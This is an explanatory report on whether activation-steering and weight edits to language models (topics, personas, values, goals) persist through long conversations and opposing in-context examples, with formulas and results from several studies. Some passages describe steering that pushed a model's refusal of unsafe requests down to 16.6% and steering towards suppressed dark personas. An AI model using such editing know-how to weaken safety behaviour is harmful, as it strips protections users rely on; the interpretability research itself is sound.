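# Do internally edited goals hold when a language model is pushed, given long contexts, or left to reason?

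## What is an internally edited goal, and what counts as reversion?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. People mostly change what a model does by writing instructions into its prompt. Researchers can also change it more directly, by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs or by rewriting part of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). They can make the model dwell on a subject, take on a character, favour a value or, most ambitiously, pursue a different goal. An *edit* is any deliberate change of this kind.

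Whether an edit lasts through a user's arguments against it, a long conversation or many pages of the model's reasoning depends on what the researcher edited and what counts as losing the edit.

### Layers, the residual stream and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes the result at that token alone. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write this as follows, with h_i for the vector of token i as it enters a layer:

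h̃_i = h_i + Attn(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i (entering the next layer) = h̃_i + MLP(h̃_i)

Researchers call the running sum the *residual stream*, and its value at one token and one layer an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that some layers write features into a few directions of the stream and that later layers read them from there. This makes the stream a good place to intervene, because a vector inserted halfway through the model reaches the later layers along with everything the earlier layers produced.

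The persistence of an edit depends a good deal on how attention stores information about earlier tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its activation. The match between a new token's query and the keys of earlier tokens determines how much of each earlier value flows into the new token. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. If a researcher alters a token's activation at layer 15, the cache holds altered keys and values for that token in the layers above, and every later token draws on them.

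### Steering

The commonest edit is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the *steering vector* and α is the *steering strength*. A positive α pushes the model towards whatever v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Strengths can't be compared across papers because papers scale them differently. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the length of v to one and then scales the strength to the size of each activation, while other papers multiply the raw vector by α.

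One standard way to get v is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They took multiple-choice questions such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. To one copy of the question they attached the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and to a second copy the letter of the opposite answer. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the activation a at the answer letter and averaged the differences over the whole data set D:

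v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, opposite answer)]

Anything the two copies share cancels out. Panickssery and colleagues then added v at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the vector for corrigibility (readiness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of +1 and lowered it to 0.45 at −1. On the same kind of test, the vector for sycophancy barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60. CAA does not strictly need pairs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form, in which v is the mean activation over one set of texts minus the mean over a contrasting set.

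A steering vector's name is the researcher's guess at its content, and the guess can be wrong. Xenos and colleagues built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. A plain difference of means then pointed largely toward the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 would be the same direction), and its score on a steering benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. If an edit made with such a vector fades in a long conversation, it is hard to tell whether the intended concept or the topic has faded.

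A second source of vectors is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each entry in the set is a *latent*, and many latents respond to something a person can name, such as cooking terms. To steer with a latent, the researcher uses its direction as v. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, did this at every generated token, using latents unrelated to the question. They also caution that many automatic labels for latents are unreliable.

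### Once, always, by removal or in the weights

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that when a model is steered at every token, small changes can compound until they degrade the text. Each push affects the remaining layers and also later tokens, which then receive a push of their own.

Their alternative is to edit once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it starts to answer. They add steering vectors to the stored keys and values at one position in the cache, in all layers. Zhu and Zhu steer only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer, with less damage to general ability. On mathematics problems, it still shaped the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning.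 Zhu and Zhu suggest that the first push may leave behind a lasting internal state, or that it may work through the text, since an answer that begins with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal without further steering. Their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

Removal is a different operation from subtraction. Subtracting αv takes the same amount from every activation, whether or not the activation contained any of v. Removal takes out exactly what is there:

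h′ = h − [(h·v)/‖v‖²] v

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suppress topics with a variant of steering that changes the activation only when it points towards the topic.

An edit can also go into the weights. Wu and colleagues do this with a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices w₁ and w₂ that they train while the original weight matrix W stays frozen. For an input x, the adapted layer computes

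xW + αx w₁w₂ᵀ = x(W + αw₁w₂ᵀ) = xW′

so the change can merge into a new matrix W′. After that, nobody has to add anything while the model runs. Every token of every conversation passes through the changed weights, and undoing the edit means restoring W.

### Goals, topics, traits and values

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo trying to reach Juliet. Filings blocked by a card stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet. A goal, then, is an outcome that a system pursues by different means as circumstances change. We can test for one by changing the circumstances and checking whether the system still pursues the same outcome.

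By that test, most edits to language models change something other than a goal. McKenzie and colleagues edited a *topic*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a latent for body positions, and the answer drifted into standing, sitting and lying. The edit changed the subject matter without giving the model an outcome to pursue. Bigelow and colleagues edited *traits*, including psychopathy and narcissism, and measured whether the model answered yes or no when asked if it would say a given statement. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, edited *values*. They steered models towards self-direction or towards security, and towards universalism (concern for others' interests) or towards power, in conversations where either side could be reasonable. A value is closer to a goal because it affects many different decisions, but giving more weight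 to autonomy in advice still falls short of trying to bring about a particular outcome.

There is some evidence that language models have internal states that fit the stricter sense. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found attention heads that encode the current sub-goal, such as merging two halves, in models doing programming tasks. The same encoding could trigger the same sub-goal in another programming language, through a different sequence of tokens. Philosophers disagree about how much such an encoding matters. Some hold that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Sceptics about language models add that a system trained to imitate human writing will look purposeful whatever happens inside it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability.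 So an edited model that seems to drop its new goal when the task gets harder may be bad at the task.

The clearest example of a goal edit comes from outside language models. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that chooses moves through a maze. In training, it earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three measures of distance predicted where it would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

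Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track where the cheese is. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze. They set one of the 32,768 activations at that depth to +5.5, as if the cheese were at the matching point in the maze. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese. The edit didn't specify any moves, and the network still found a route around the walls of each new maze, so this looks like a change of goal rather than a change of habit.

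The edits gave only partial control. On 13 × 13 mazes, a score for how readily the network takes the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either. Some of the cheese-seeking machinery lay outside these eleven channels.

The edit may also not have changed the goal at all. The network may have been pursuing cheese throughout, and the edit may have changed only where it represented the cheese as being. Mini and colleagues report something similar for a related edit, a "cheese vector" made by subtracting activations without cheese from activations with it. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, while adding it did nothing. Behaviour alone can't show whether the goal changed. That depends on the *depth* of the edit, meaning how far later computation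 uses the edited value as the model's own.

### What counts as going back

*Reversion* occurs when a model returns to the behaviour it showed before the edit while still writing fluently. For example, a model steered towards security has reverted if it is recommending independence again by the eighth turn. Liscio and colleagues found that value edits that looked successful early on often faded or reversed within a few turns.

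Reversion while the researcher is still applying the edit is called *resistance*. For example, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off mid-answer and returns to the question even though the steering vector is still acting on every token.

*Collapse* is the loss of the edited behaviour because the text has become repetitive or incoherent. It usually happens when the edit is too strong. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones made the writing worse, and McKenzie and colleagues saw answers become repetitive at high boosts. Collapse and reversion both lower a simple count of how often the edited behaviour appears, so an experiment needs a separate measure of fluency to distinguish them. Liscio and colleagues used a judge model to score coherence and also counted reused sentences. They found that steering through activations reverted less than steering through prompts,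 but the conversation broke down in one direction of the value trade-off.

Reversion is trivial if a researcher adds a vector at every token, then stops, and the old behaviour comes back. This shows only that the vector caused the changed behaviour. The result is less trivial if the cache and transcript are kept, because both still carry traces of the steered tokens. With a one-time edit, the whole experiment takes place after the intervention has ended, so reversion is a real finding. Experimenters should therefore record whether the edit was on and whether the model kept its old cache.

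### Retention

Unedited models also drift, so a fall in the edited behaviour does not by itself mean that the edit is weakening. Liscio and colleagues ran control conversations in which neither side had instructions about values. Between the first turn and the tenth, Qwen3-14B moved 0.97 towards universalism and away from power in one set of scenarios, and 0.87 towards security and away from self-direction in the other, on a scale built from standardised scores. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. Comparing a steered model at turn ten with an unsteered one at turn one therefore cannot separate these shifts from changes in the edit's effect.

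*Retention* avoids the mix-up by putting an unedited model through the same pressure:

retention = (S_t − B_t) / (S_0 − B_0)

S is the edited model's score, and B is the unedited model's score. The subscript 0 marks the start, and t marks a point under pressure. This measure was created for this report and is not standard in the field.

In an invented example, the edited model initially shows the target behaviour in 80% of its answers and the unedited model in 20%, so the edit adds 60 percentage points. After ten turns of the same argument, the edited model falls to 50% and the unedited model to 5%. The edit now adds 45 points, so retention is 45/60 = 0.75. Using the original 20% baseline would give (50 − 20)/60 = 0.5 and wrongly suggest that the edit had lost half its effect. A retention of 0 means the edited model behaves no differently from an unedited one under the same pressure, and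 a retention above 1 means the edit makes more difference than it did at the start.

The answer depends on the scale, so a retention figure means little unless its scale is given. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, while log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretch out those ends. In log-odds, the gap in the example is 2.77 at the start and 2.94 under pressure. That is a retention of 1.06, so the edit has lost nothing on that scale. Log-odds are useful here because Bigelow and colleagues found that the effects of steering and context roughly add up on that scale. Percentages are still a better guide to how often a user will see the behaviour.

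Retention is unreliable when the edit is weak. If an edit moved the score only from 20 to 24, an error of two points in S_t changes retention by 50 percentage points. If the model collapses into gibberish that scores zero, the result can also be mistaken for reversion. Scoring only the fluent answers excludes the gibberish, but those may be the answers the edit affected least. The share of answers that collapsed should therefore be reported alongside retention.

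## Does an edit fade when the conversation simply gets longer?

A written instruction can weaken over a long conversation even if nobody argues with it. A steering vector should last longer because it is added at every token, so its effect doesn't depend on the model attending to earlier text. In tests so far, steering has usually kept the model on a topic for longer than a single instruction. But the surrounding text can become incoherent, and one trained steering method lost more than half of its effect within ten turns. The edits in these tests targeted topics, facts about a user and preferences, none of which is a goal in the strict sense.

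### Why an instruction fades

An instruction in the prompt acts on later text through attention. When the model produces a new token, each attention head (one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer) gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one:

weight of token j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/√d)

Here q is the new token's query, k_j is the key of earlier token j, and d is the number of dimensions in these vectors. Each token added to the conversation adds a term to the sum in the denominator, so attention is divided between the instruction and a growing amount of other text.

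Suppose the instruction takes up 20 tokens, each with 20 times the attention weight of an ordinary token. With n ordinary tokens in the context, the instruction's share of the attention is 400/(400 + n), which is half after 400 tokens, 9% after 4,000 and 1% after 40,000. The instruction keeps its share if the match score (the exponent in the formula) rises by about 2.3 each time the context grows tenfold, and this may happen in some attention heads. Still, *DIAL* (2026), a paper on steering with adjustable strength, gives this decay of attention as the reason models drift away from an instruction they received only once.

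A one-time edit has much the same weakness. Zhu and Zhu show that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token changes an attention head's output exactly as adding one more token to the prompt would. When the conditions hold only roughly, the possible error grows in proportion to how far off they are. Later text can therefore dilute a one-time edit as it would an extra token in the prompt. The same could happen to the one-time cache edits of Belitsky and colleagues. Their main tests used benchmark questions that the model answers in one reply, so they don't show whether the edits last through a long conversation.

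A vector added at every token avoids this problem. The model's current activation receives the push directly, and the formula h + αv has no term for the number of earlier tokens. Xenos and colleagues scale the push to each activation, so the vector added directly has the same relative size at token 10 and at token 6,000.

### How steering builds up

The dose may be constant, but its effects pile up in the key-value cache. Suppose researchers steer the output of layer 21. If we ignore the rescaling that happens inside each layer, the value that the next layer stores for a steered token contains an extra αW_V v, where W_V is the matrix that turns activations into values. A later token then picks up

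p · αW_V v

from the cache, where p is the share of its attention that falls on steered tokens. It also receives its own push. At the start of the first answer, p is close to zero if the researchers steer only the replies, because the context holds only what the user wrote. Several turns later, most of the context may consist of steered replies. The total push has then grown although nobody changed α.

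Steering also shifts the keys. For a given query, it adds about the same amount to the match score of every steered token, ignoring position information. If that amount is positive, the model attends more to its own earlier replies and less to the user's questions.

On this rough calculation, the cache alone can't increase the push forever, because the share p never exceeds one and there are only so many layers above the edit. Those limits don't apply to feedback through the text. A steered model writes a sentence full of the concept, reads it back as context, and so becomes more likely to write another. If it starts to repeat itself, the repetition becomes context too. Belitsky and colleagues warn about such compounding, but they rely on intuition and don't measure it. Their one-time edit avoids the build-up because the network does not process the stored keys and values again, but later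 text can dilute the edit.

### Twenty turns on one topic

Xenos and colleagues tested what happens over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They compared several kinds of steering vector, including their own, which they call Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). CCS tries to strip the vector of everything except the intended concept. It starts from the average activation μ_t for the target concept and subtracts μ_G, the average over all the concepts in the data set. It then keeps only the part that lies in directions where the target concept varies more than the others do:

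v = P(μ_t − μ_G)

P is the projection onto those directions. In the test with lopsided training topics, this cut the vector's cosine similarity to the unwanted topic to 0.071.

The long conversations used five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods: textures, drug regulation, negative reviews of art, mathematics, and islands and other places. Each method was tested in 30 conversations. Each conversation began with a request, followed by 19 fixed follow-ups that named no subject and made sense only in light of the earlier replies. Replies could be up to 300 tokens long, and the steered states stayed in the cache throughout. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for both the concept and fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1.

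The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged over the first three turns and then over the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT (maps activations from one distribution to another) | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
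| No edit | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

CAA's fall from 36% to 10% happened because its replies lost fluency, not because the edit wore off. The first two columns show that the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, while fluent replies almost vanished. In this report's terms, that is collapse, and Xenos and colleagues attribute it to repetition loops. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept gradually dropped out, which is reversion.

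Retention on the concept column alone is 1.03 for CCS, 0.98 for CAA and 0.78 for the system prompt. On replies that pass both tests, it is 0.86 for CCS and only 0.24 for CAA. CCS also lost fluency while keeping the concept, but much less than CAA did.

I would not lean on the final gap between CCS and the system prompt.

 80% against 71% is a difference of about eight replies out of 90, and the replies come from only 30 conversations.

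The scoring was also lenient. The judge was told to ignore grammar and coherence when it rated the concept, so a reply that keeps repeating the names of islands can still count as being about islands. After the first turn, nobody scored whether the reply answered the user, so a model that rambled fluently about islands would pass. The models also always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely.

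It's also unclear how much of the collapse came from the cache. Every later turn included both the steered cache and the degraded transcript, and either could have caused the next bad reply. Rebuilding the cache from the same transcript with steering off, then continuing the conversation, could separate the two effects. The test also doesn't prove that cleaner vectors explain the advantage of CCS, because each method ran at its own strength, chosen based on its first-turn performance.

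### Ten turns with a trained adapter

*DIAL* tested a more elaborate kind of steering and got a different failure. Its method attaches a small trained network, an adapter, to one layer of a frozen model. The adapter reads a written instruction and computes a fresh edit at each token. It predicts a direction u and a threshold τ, and moves the activation only if it falls short of the threshold:

h′ = h + max(τ − u·h, 0) u

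A further step adjusts the length of the result. To train the adapter, the researchers ran the model with and without the instruction and combined the two sets of next-token probabilities:

p_a ∝ p_without^(1−a) × p_with^a

At a = 1, this is ordinary prompting. At a = 2, it exaggerates the difference the instruction makes, and the adapter learns to imitate the result.

The multi-turn test combined ten separate requests into one conversation for each concept and kept all the replies in the context. The adapter steered every token at level 2. For comparison, a prompt stated the concept once, in the first user message. A third method used a low-rank adapter in the weights, which took its concept from a short line at the start of the first reply. Two judge models scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept.

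| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt, stated once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Weight adapter, cued once | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Without steering, the score was 0.16. If we use that as the baseline for every turn, the steering adapter kept 38% of its effect at turn ten and the prompt kept 3%. Harder requests don't explain the adapter's decline, because over turns two to ten it scored 0.65 lower than it did when the same requests were asked alone.

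Length can't fully explain why the prompt did far worse here than in the 20-turn test, because most of the loss came between the first and second turns. A request to work in a concept may seem to apply only to the user message that contains it. In the 20-turn test, the request was in the system prompt and covered all of the model's responses, and the follow-ups continued one discussion. When *DIAL* repeated the prompt in every user turn, the concept score at turn ten was still 1.27. The weight adapter reached 1.35 when its cue opened every reply. Adding the steering adapter to the repeated prompt gave 1.62, the best result of the three.

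The steering adapter's own fade is harder to explain. A more likely cause than dilution of the instruction is that the adapter was trained on single-turn replies, and the activations in later turns differed from those in its training. Dilution is unlikely because the adapter takes only the current activation, the instruction and the 16 most recent edited activations as input, however long the conversation is.

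A second training run supports this. The researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns, of 200 to 700 tokens, before half the training requests and changed nothing else. The retrained adapter's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, while the original adapter scored 0.75 at turn ten. Training took 12.0 GPU-hours instead of 4.06.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance to the request and fluency, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.69. But an overall score of 1.33 requires an average concept score of at least about 0.8, even if the other two ratings are perfect, so the concept itself held up better. For this method, at least, much of the fade came from how the adapter was trained and was easy to fix.

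### When only the vector is left

In the extreme case, the conversation is so long or so far in the past that the original text is gone and only a vector remains. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) describes a memory of this kind, built for Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. A user first tells the model something, such as "I can't stand jazz music", and then sends an ordinary follow-up. The memory stores how much the statement changed the model's activations, averaged over the follow-up. In a later conversation, it adds this change back at three late layers whenever the subject is similar enough.

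When a reply needed a stored fact, such as the name of the user's dog, the models used it correctly and coherently at most 15% of the time, compared with 96–98% when the fact was in the context. Raising the strength made the results worse. At a strength of 2, 82% of replies fell into loops, typically repeating the dog's name.

Jumle's explanation is that the model normally works out afresh what an earlier statement means for each new question. Write e(x) for the change that the statement would make when the model answers question x. We can split it into an average part and a part that depends on the question:

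e(x) = ē + d(x)

A stored vector can hold something like the average, ē, but it loses d(x). The average is useful for a fact like being vegetarian, which pushes the model in roughly the same direction for most questions about food. A dog's name matters only at the one place in a reply where it belongs, so its average amounts to a push to say "Pepper" whatever the question.

A follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B fits this account. Jumle stated a dog's name in the context, asked for it, and then swapped in activations from a run with a different name. This could completely change the model's preferred answer when done where the name had been stated, but had no effect at the word "dog" in the question. The models were retrieving the name from where the user gave it, and adding a vector elsewhere can't reproduce that.

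Preferences did slightly better. Jumle scored recommendations from −1 (against the user's trait) to +1 (in line with it). At a strength of 1, stored preferences such as vegetarianism raised the score by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the preference was stated in the context. At a strength of 2, the main judge model rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's as incoherent. Jumle had predicted a clear gain at both strengths, and that prediction failed. A majority vote of three judges from other model families was more lenient and found gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at a strength of 2, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which models judge coherence.

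Some stored preferences had the opposite of their intended effect. When the stored vector was the difference between disliking jazz and loving jazz, later replies moved away from jazz. When it was the difference between disliking jazz and disliking various other things, the larger model recommended Miles Davis. Across the stored dislikes, vectors of this second kind shifted the score in the wrong direction in both models, by −0.38 and −0.37. They kept the subject of the preference but not whether it was a like or a dislike. Such an edit could persist without fading and still make the model pursue the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

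A constant vector can't specify the different actions that a goal requires as circumstances change. At best it can make the model favour an outcome, with later layers computing how to reach it, as happened when the maze network found new routes to the edited cheese location. Jumle's vectors had little chance of working this way, because in the smaller model they were added after blocks 20, 21 and 23 of 24, leaving few layers after them. But a preliminary sweep from layer 4 upwards found fact-specific effects only in the last five layers. An edit in the middle of the network may be able to carry a goal even though it can't carry a dog's name, but these experiments don't test that.

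### How long is long?

None of these tests comes close to filling a modern context window. Twenty replies of at most 300 tokens each add up to no more than 6,000 tokens, plus some short follow-ups. *DIAL*'s long-context training added at most 2,800 tokens of earlier conversation. Qwen3-8B accepts about 32,000 tokens without special extensions, and several commercial models accept around a million.

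The results don't extrapolate easily to longer conversations. By the rough calculation above, the build-up in the cache should level off once steered replies take up most of the model's attention, which could happen within the first few thousand tokens. A conversation that is still fluent at that point may stay fluent for a long time. However, the text could start looping at any point, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that the steering strength may need to decline over time in conversations longer than 20 turns.

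A context can also become long in a single turn. If a user pastes in a 100,000-token report and the researchers steer only the model's replies, the report enters the cache unedited. The steered share of the context then drops sharply, and the replies also depend on far more unedited text, even if none of that text supports a different goal. Neither multi-turn test included such a document.

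## How much opposing text does it take to override an edit?

Text that supports the opposite behaviour can override an edit, and a modest amount is sometimes enough. A long neutral document can only weaken the edit. Bigelow and colleagues steered small models away from a personality trait while including up to 128 examples of it in the prompt. With enough examples, the models showed the trait anyway. Stronger steering raised the number of examples needed, and a formula with four fitted constants predicted that number well.

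The edits in this section targeted personality traits, formatting rules and the refusal of unsafe requests, none of which is a goal in the strict sense.

### One scale for steering and context

The formula compares two hypotheses about how the model should answer. Write c for the behaviour that the examples show, such as answering as a psychopath would, and c′ for everything else. Write x for the examples themselves. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after the model has read them:

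p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which measure how far the model leans towards c before it reads any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better c explains the examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of c = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Bigelow and colleagues call this the model's belief in c, although they measure only the probability of an answer that fits c. They propose that steering changes the prior term and examples change the likelihood term.

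Each example consists of a question and an answer, and every answer fits c. If each one counted equally against c′, the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. In language models, later examples count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the nth example contributes A/n^α. Then N examples together contribute about

∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = [A/(1 − α)] N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Here A is the size of the first example's contribution, α is the rate at which examples lose force, and γ is shorthand for A/(1 − α). At α = 0, every example counts fully. (Earlier formulas used α for the steering strength. In this one, the steering strength is m.)

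The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations. If that is right, a weighted sum of the activation h gives the log-odds of c, up to a constant. Adding m times the steering vector v changes the sum like this:

w·(h + mv) = w·h + m(w·v)

The added term doesn't contain h, so it shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the model has read. The shift per unit of steering strength is a = w·v. Bigelow and colleagues estimate a from the model's answers, because a vector made with CAA only approximates the true direction of the concept.

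Putting the parts together gives

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. It expresses the baseline bias, the side that the unedited model already favours, and it is negative if the model is disinclined to show c. The probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

### The crossover point

The model is equally likely to show c or its rival when the log-odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the *crossover point*:

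N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. If it is positive, the model already favours c without any examples.

For example, if γ = 1, α = 0.5 and b = −2, the evidence is the square root of N. A negative a·m means the researcher is steering against c.

| Push (a·m) | Log-odds with no examples | Probability of c with no examples | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 4 |
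| −2 | −4 | 1.8% | 16 |
| −4 | −6 | 0.25% | 36 |

The stronger push takes 20 more examples to overcome than the weaker one, but it looks hardly better when tested without examples, because both make c very rare. A short test can therefore miss most of the difference in how much opposing text two edits can withstand.

The switch can also look sudden. At a push of −4, the model shows c 12% of the time after 16 examples, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Testing this edit with only a dozen examples would therefore give little warning of how the model behaves after fifty more.

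The crossover point depends heavily on α. If every example counted fully (α = 0), the three crossover points would be 2, 4 and 6. At α = 0.75, they would be 16, 256 and 1,296. So a small error in estimating α can produce a large error in the predicted crossover point, especially for strong edits.

Under the formula, the edited and unedited models differ by exactly a·m in log-odds at any number of examples, so the edit keeps its full strength on that scale (retention is always 1). Its effect on the probability of c still varies, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 100%. With a push of −4, the edit lowers the probability of c by 12 percentage points when there are no examples, by 76 points after 16 examples and by less than 2 points after 100.

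The assumed curve also implies that enough opposing examples will override any finite push, as long as α is below 1, because γN^(1−α) grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed a·m. Nobody has observed this at very large N. If α were above 1, the contributions A/n^α would have a finite sum, so a strong enough push could hold against any number of examples.

In practice, an edit only has to hold against as much text as fits in the context window. With the illustrative constants, moving the crossover point to 1,000 examples takes a push of about −30, more than seven times the push that moved it to 36. A real model may break down under a push that large.

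### How well the formula predicts

The main tests used five personas that developers train models to avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each example contained a question about whether the model would say a statement, along with the answer that fit the persona. That answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the persona by always answering "yes".

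Bigelow and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered each model at the layer that worked best and averaged its answers over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona and model. In each fit, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths and then predicted the answers at those strengths.

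Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

These are good results for a formula with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. The left-out strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, and the constants came from the same persona and model. The formula therefore can't be used to predict how many examples will override a new edit until someone has measured how the model responds to that edit and to opposing examples. A correlation also doesn't show how many examples the predicted crossover point was off by.

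The same approach worked on Llama-3.1-70B, again with a correlation of 0.98. It began to match the personas after a few examples, sooner than the smaller models usually did. On a different task, where the examples taught a model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, the correlation was 0.96, but the model needed many more examples. So there's no general answer to how much opposing text overrides an edit, even when the examples are clear and consistent.

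*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of steering with that of a smaller number of in-context examples. The edit targeted the refusal of unsafe requests in Gemma-2-9B, which handled 70.4% of adversarial prompts safely when unedited. With up to 16 examples of good or bad answers in the context, the safe-response rate ranged from 58.8% to 83.4%. Steering had a much larger effect, with rates ranging from 16.6% to 100%.

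The examples lowered safety by at most 0.5 in log-odds, while steering lowered it by up to 2.5. On the square-root curve in the illustration, producing five times the effect would take about 24 times as many examples. But Wang and colleagues found that adding examples did not always move the model in the intended direction, which a smooth curve can't capture. They did not test hundreds of examples, where context might have matched the effect of steering.

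### Where the formula stops working

Steering had a roughly constant effect on the log-odds only over a limited range of strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, this range was −3 to +3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to +1.5 for the other two personas. At much larger strengths, the answers moved towards an even split between yes and no, even when the prompt contained many examples. The model then no longer follows either the edit or the context, which is closer to collapse than to reversion.

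Wang and colleagues' experiments show how easily a researcher could mistake such a collapse for success. Large positive strengths gave the model a safety score of 100% but made it much less fluent. Strengths below −8 should have made the model unsafe, but it also scored 100% because it was repeating harmless tokens.

The limited range matters for the claim about unlimited evidence. A real model breaks down when pushed too hard, which limits how far the crossover point can be delayed. Under the formula, a researcher could delay it as long as they like by pushing harder.

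Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, another small model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the traits non-linearly or not distinctly enough, or that their method may have produced poor vectors.

An edit's crossover point also depends on whether the edit works with or against the baseline bias. In the main experiments, steering away from a persona reinforced what the model already did, and the examples showed behaviour its training had suppressed. An edit that installs a new goal instead pushes the model into unusual behaviour, and any text that supports the model's normal behaviour works against the edit.

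The illustrative numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the edit now pushes towards the suppressed behaviour with a·m = +4, and each example shows the default:

log-odds of the edited behaviour = 4 − 2 − √N

The crossover point is now 4 examples, compared with 36 when a push of the same size worked with the baseline bias. Raising it to 36 would take a push of +8. This assumes that an example of normal behaviour carries the same weight as an example of a suppressed persona, which may not be true.

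Bigelow and colleagues came closer to this situation when they tested traits that models tend to show anyway, such as an interest in science or music, because steering away from these traits meant steering away from the default. The formula still captured the overall pattern, but the correlation fell to 0.87, and the models sometimes responded more sharply to examples or levelled off earlier than the formula predicts. So the formula seems less reliable in the case that matters most for an installed goal.

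N also counts only evidence, so the formula doesn't account for the fading that can happen when neutral text makes a conversation longer. It's unclear how to count an argument. A user who gives one good reason to abandon an edited value has supplied no examples, and the formula has no way to convert reasons into examples. It also doesn't cover a dispute over several turns, because the earlier answers in these prompts were all scripted, while in a real conversation the edited model's own replies become part of the evidence.

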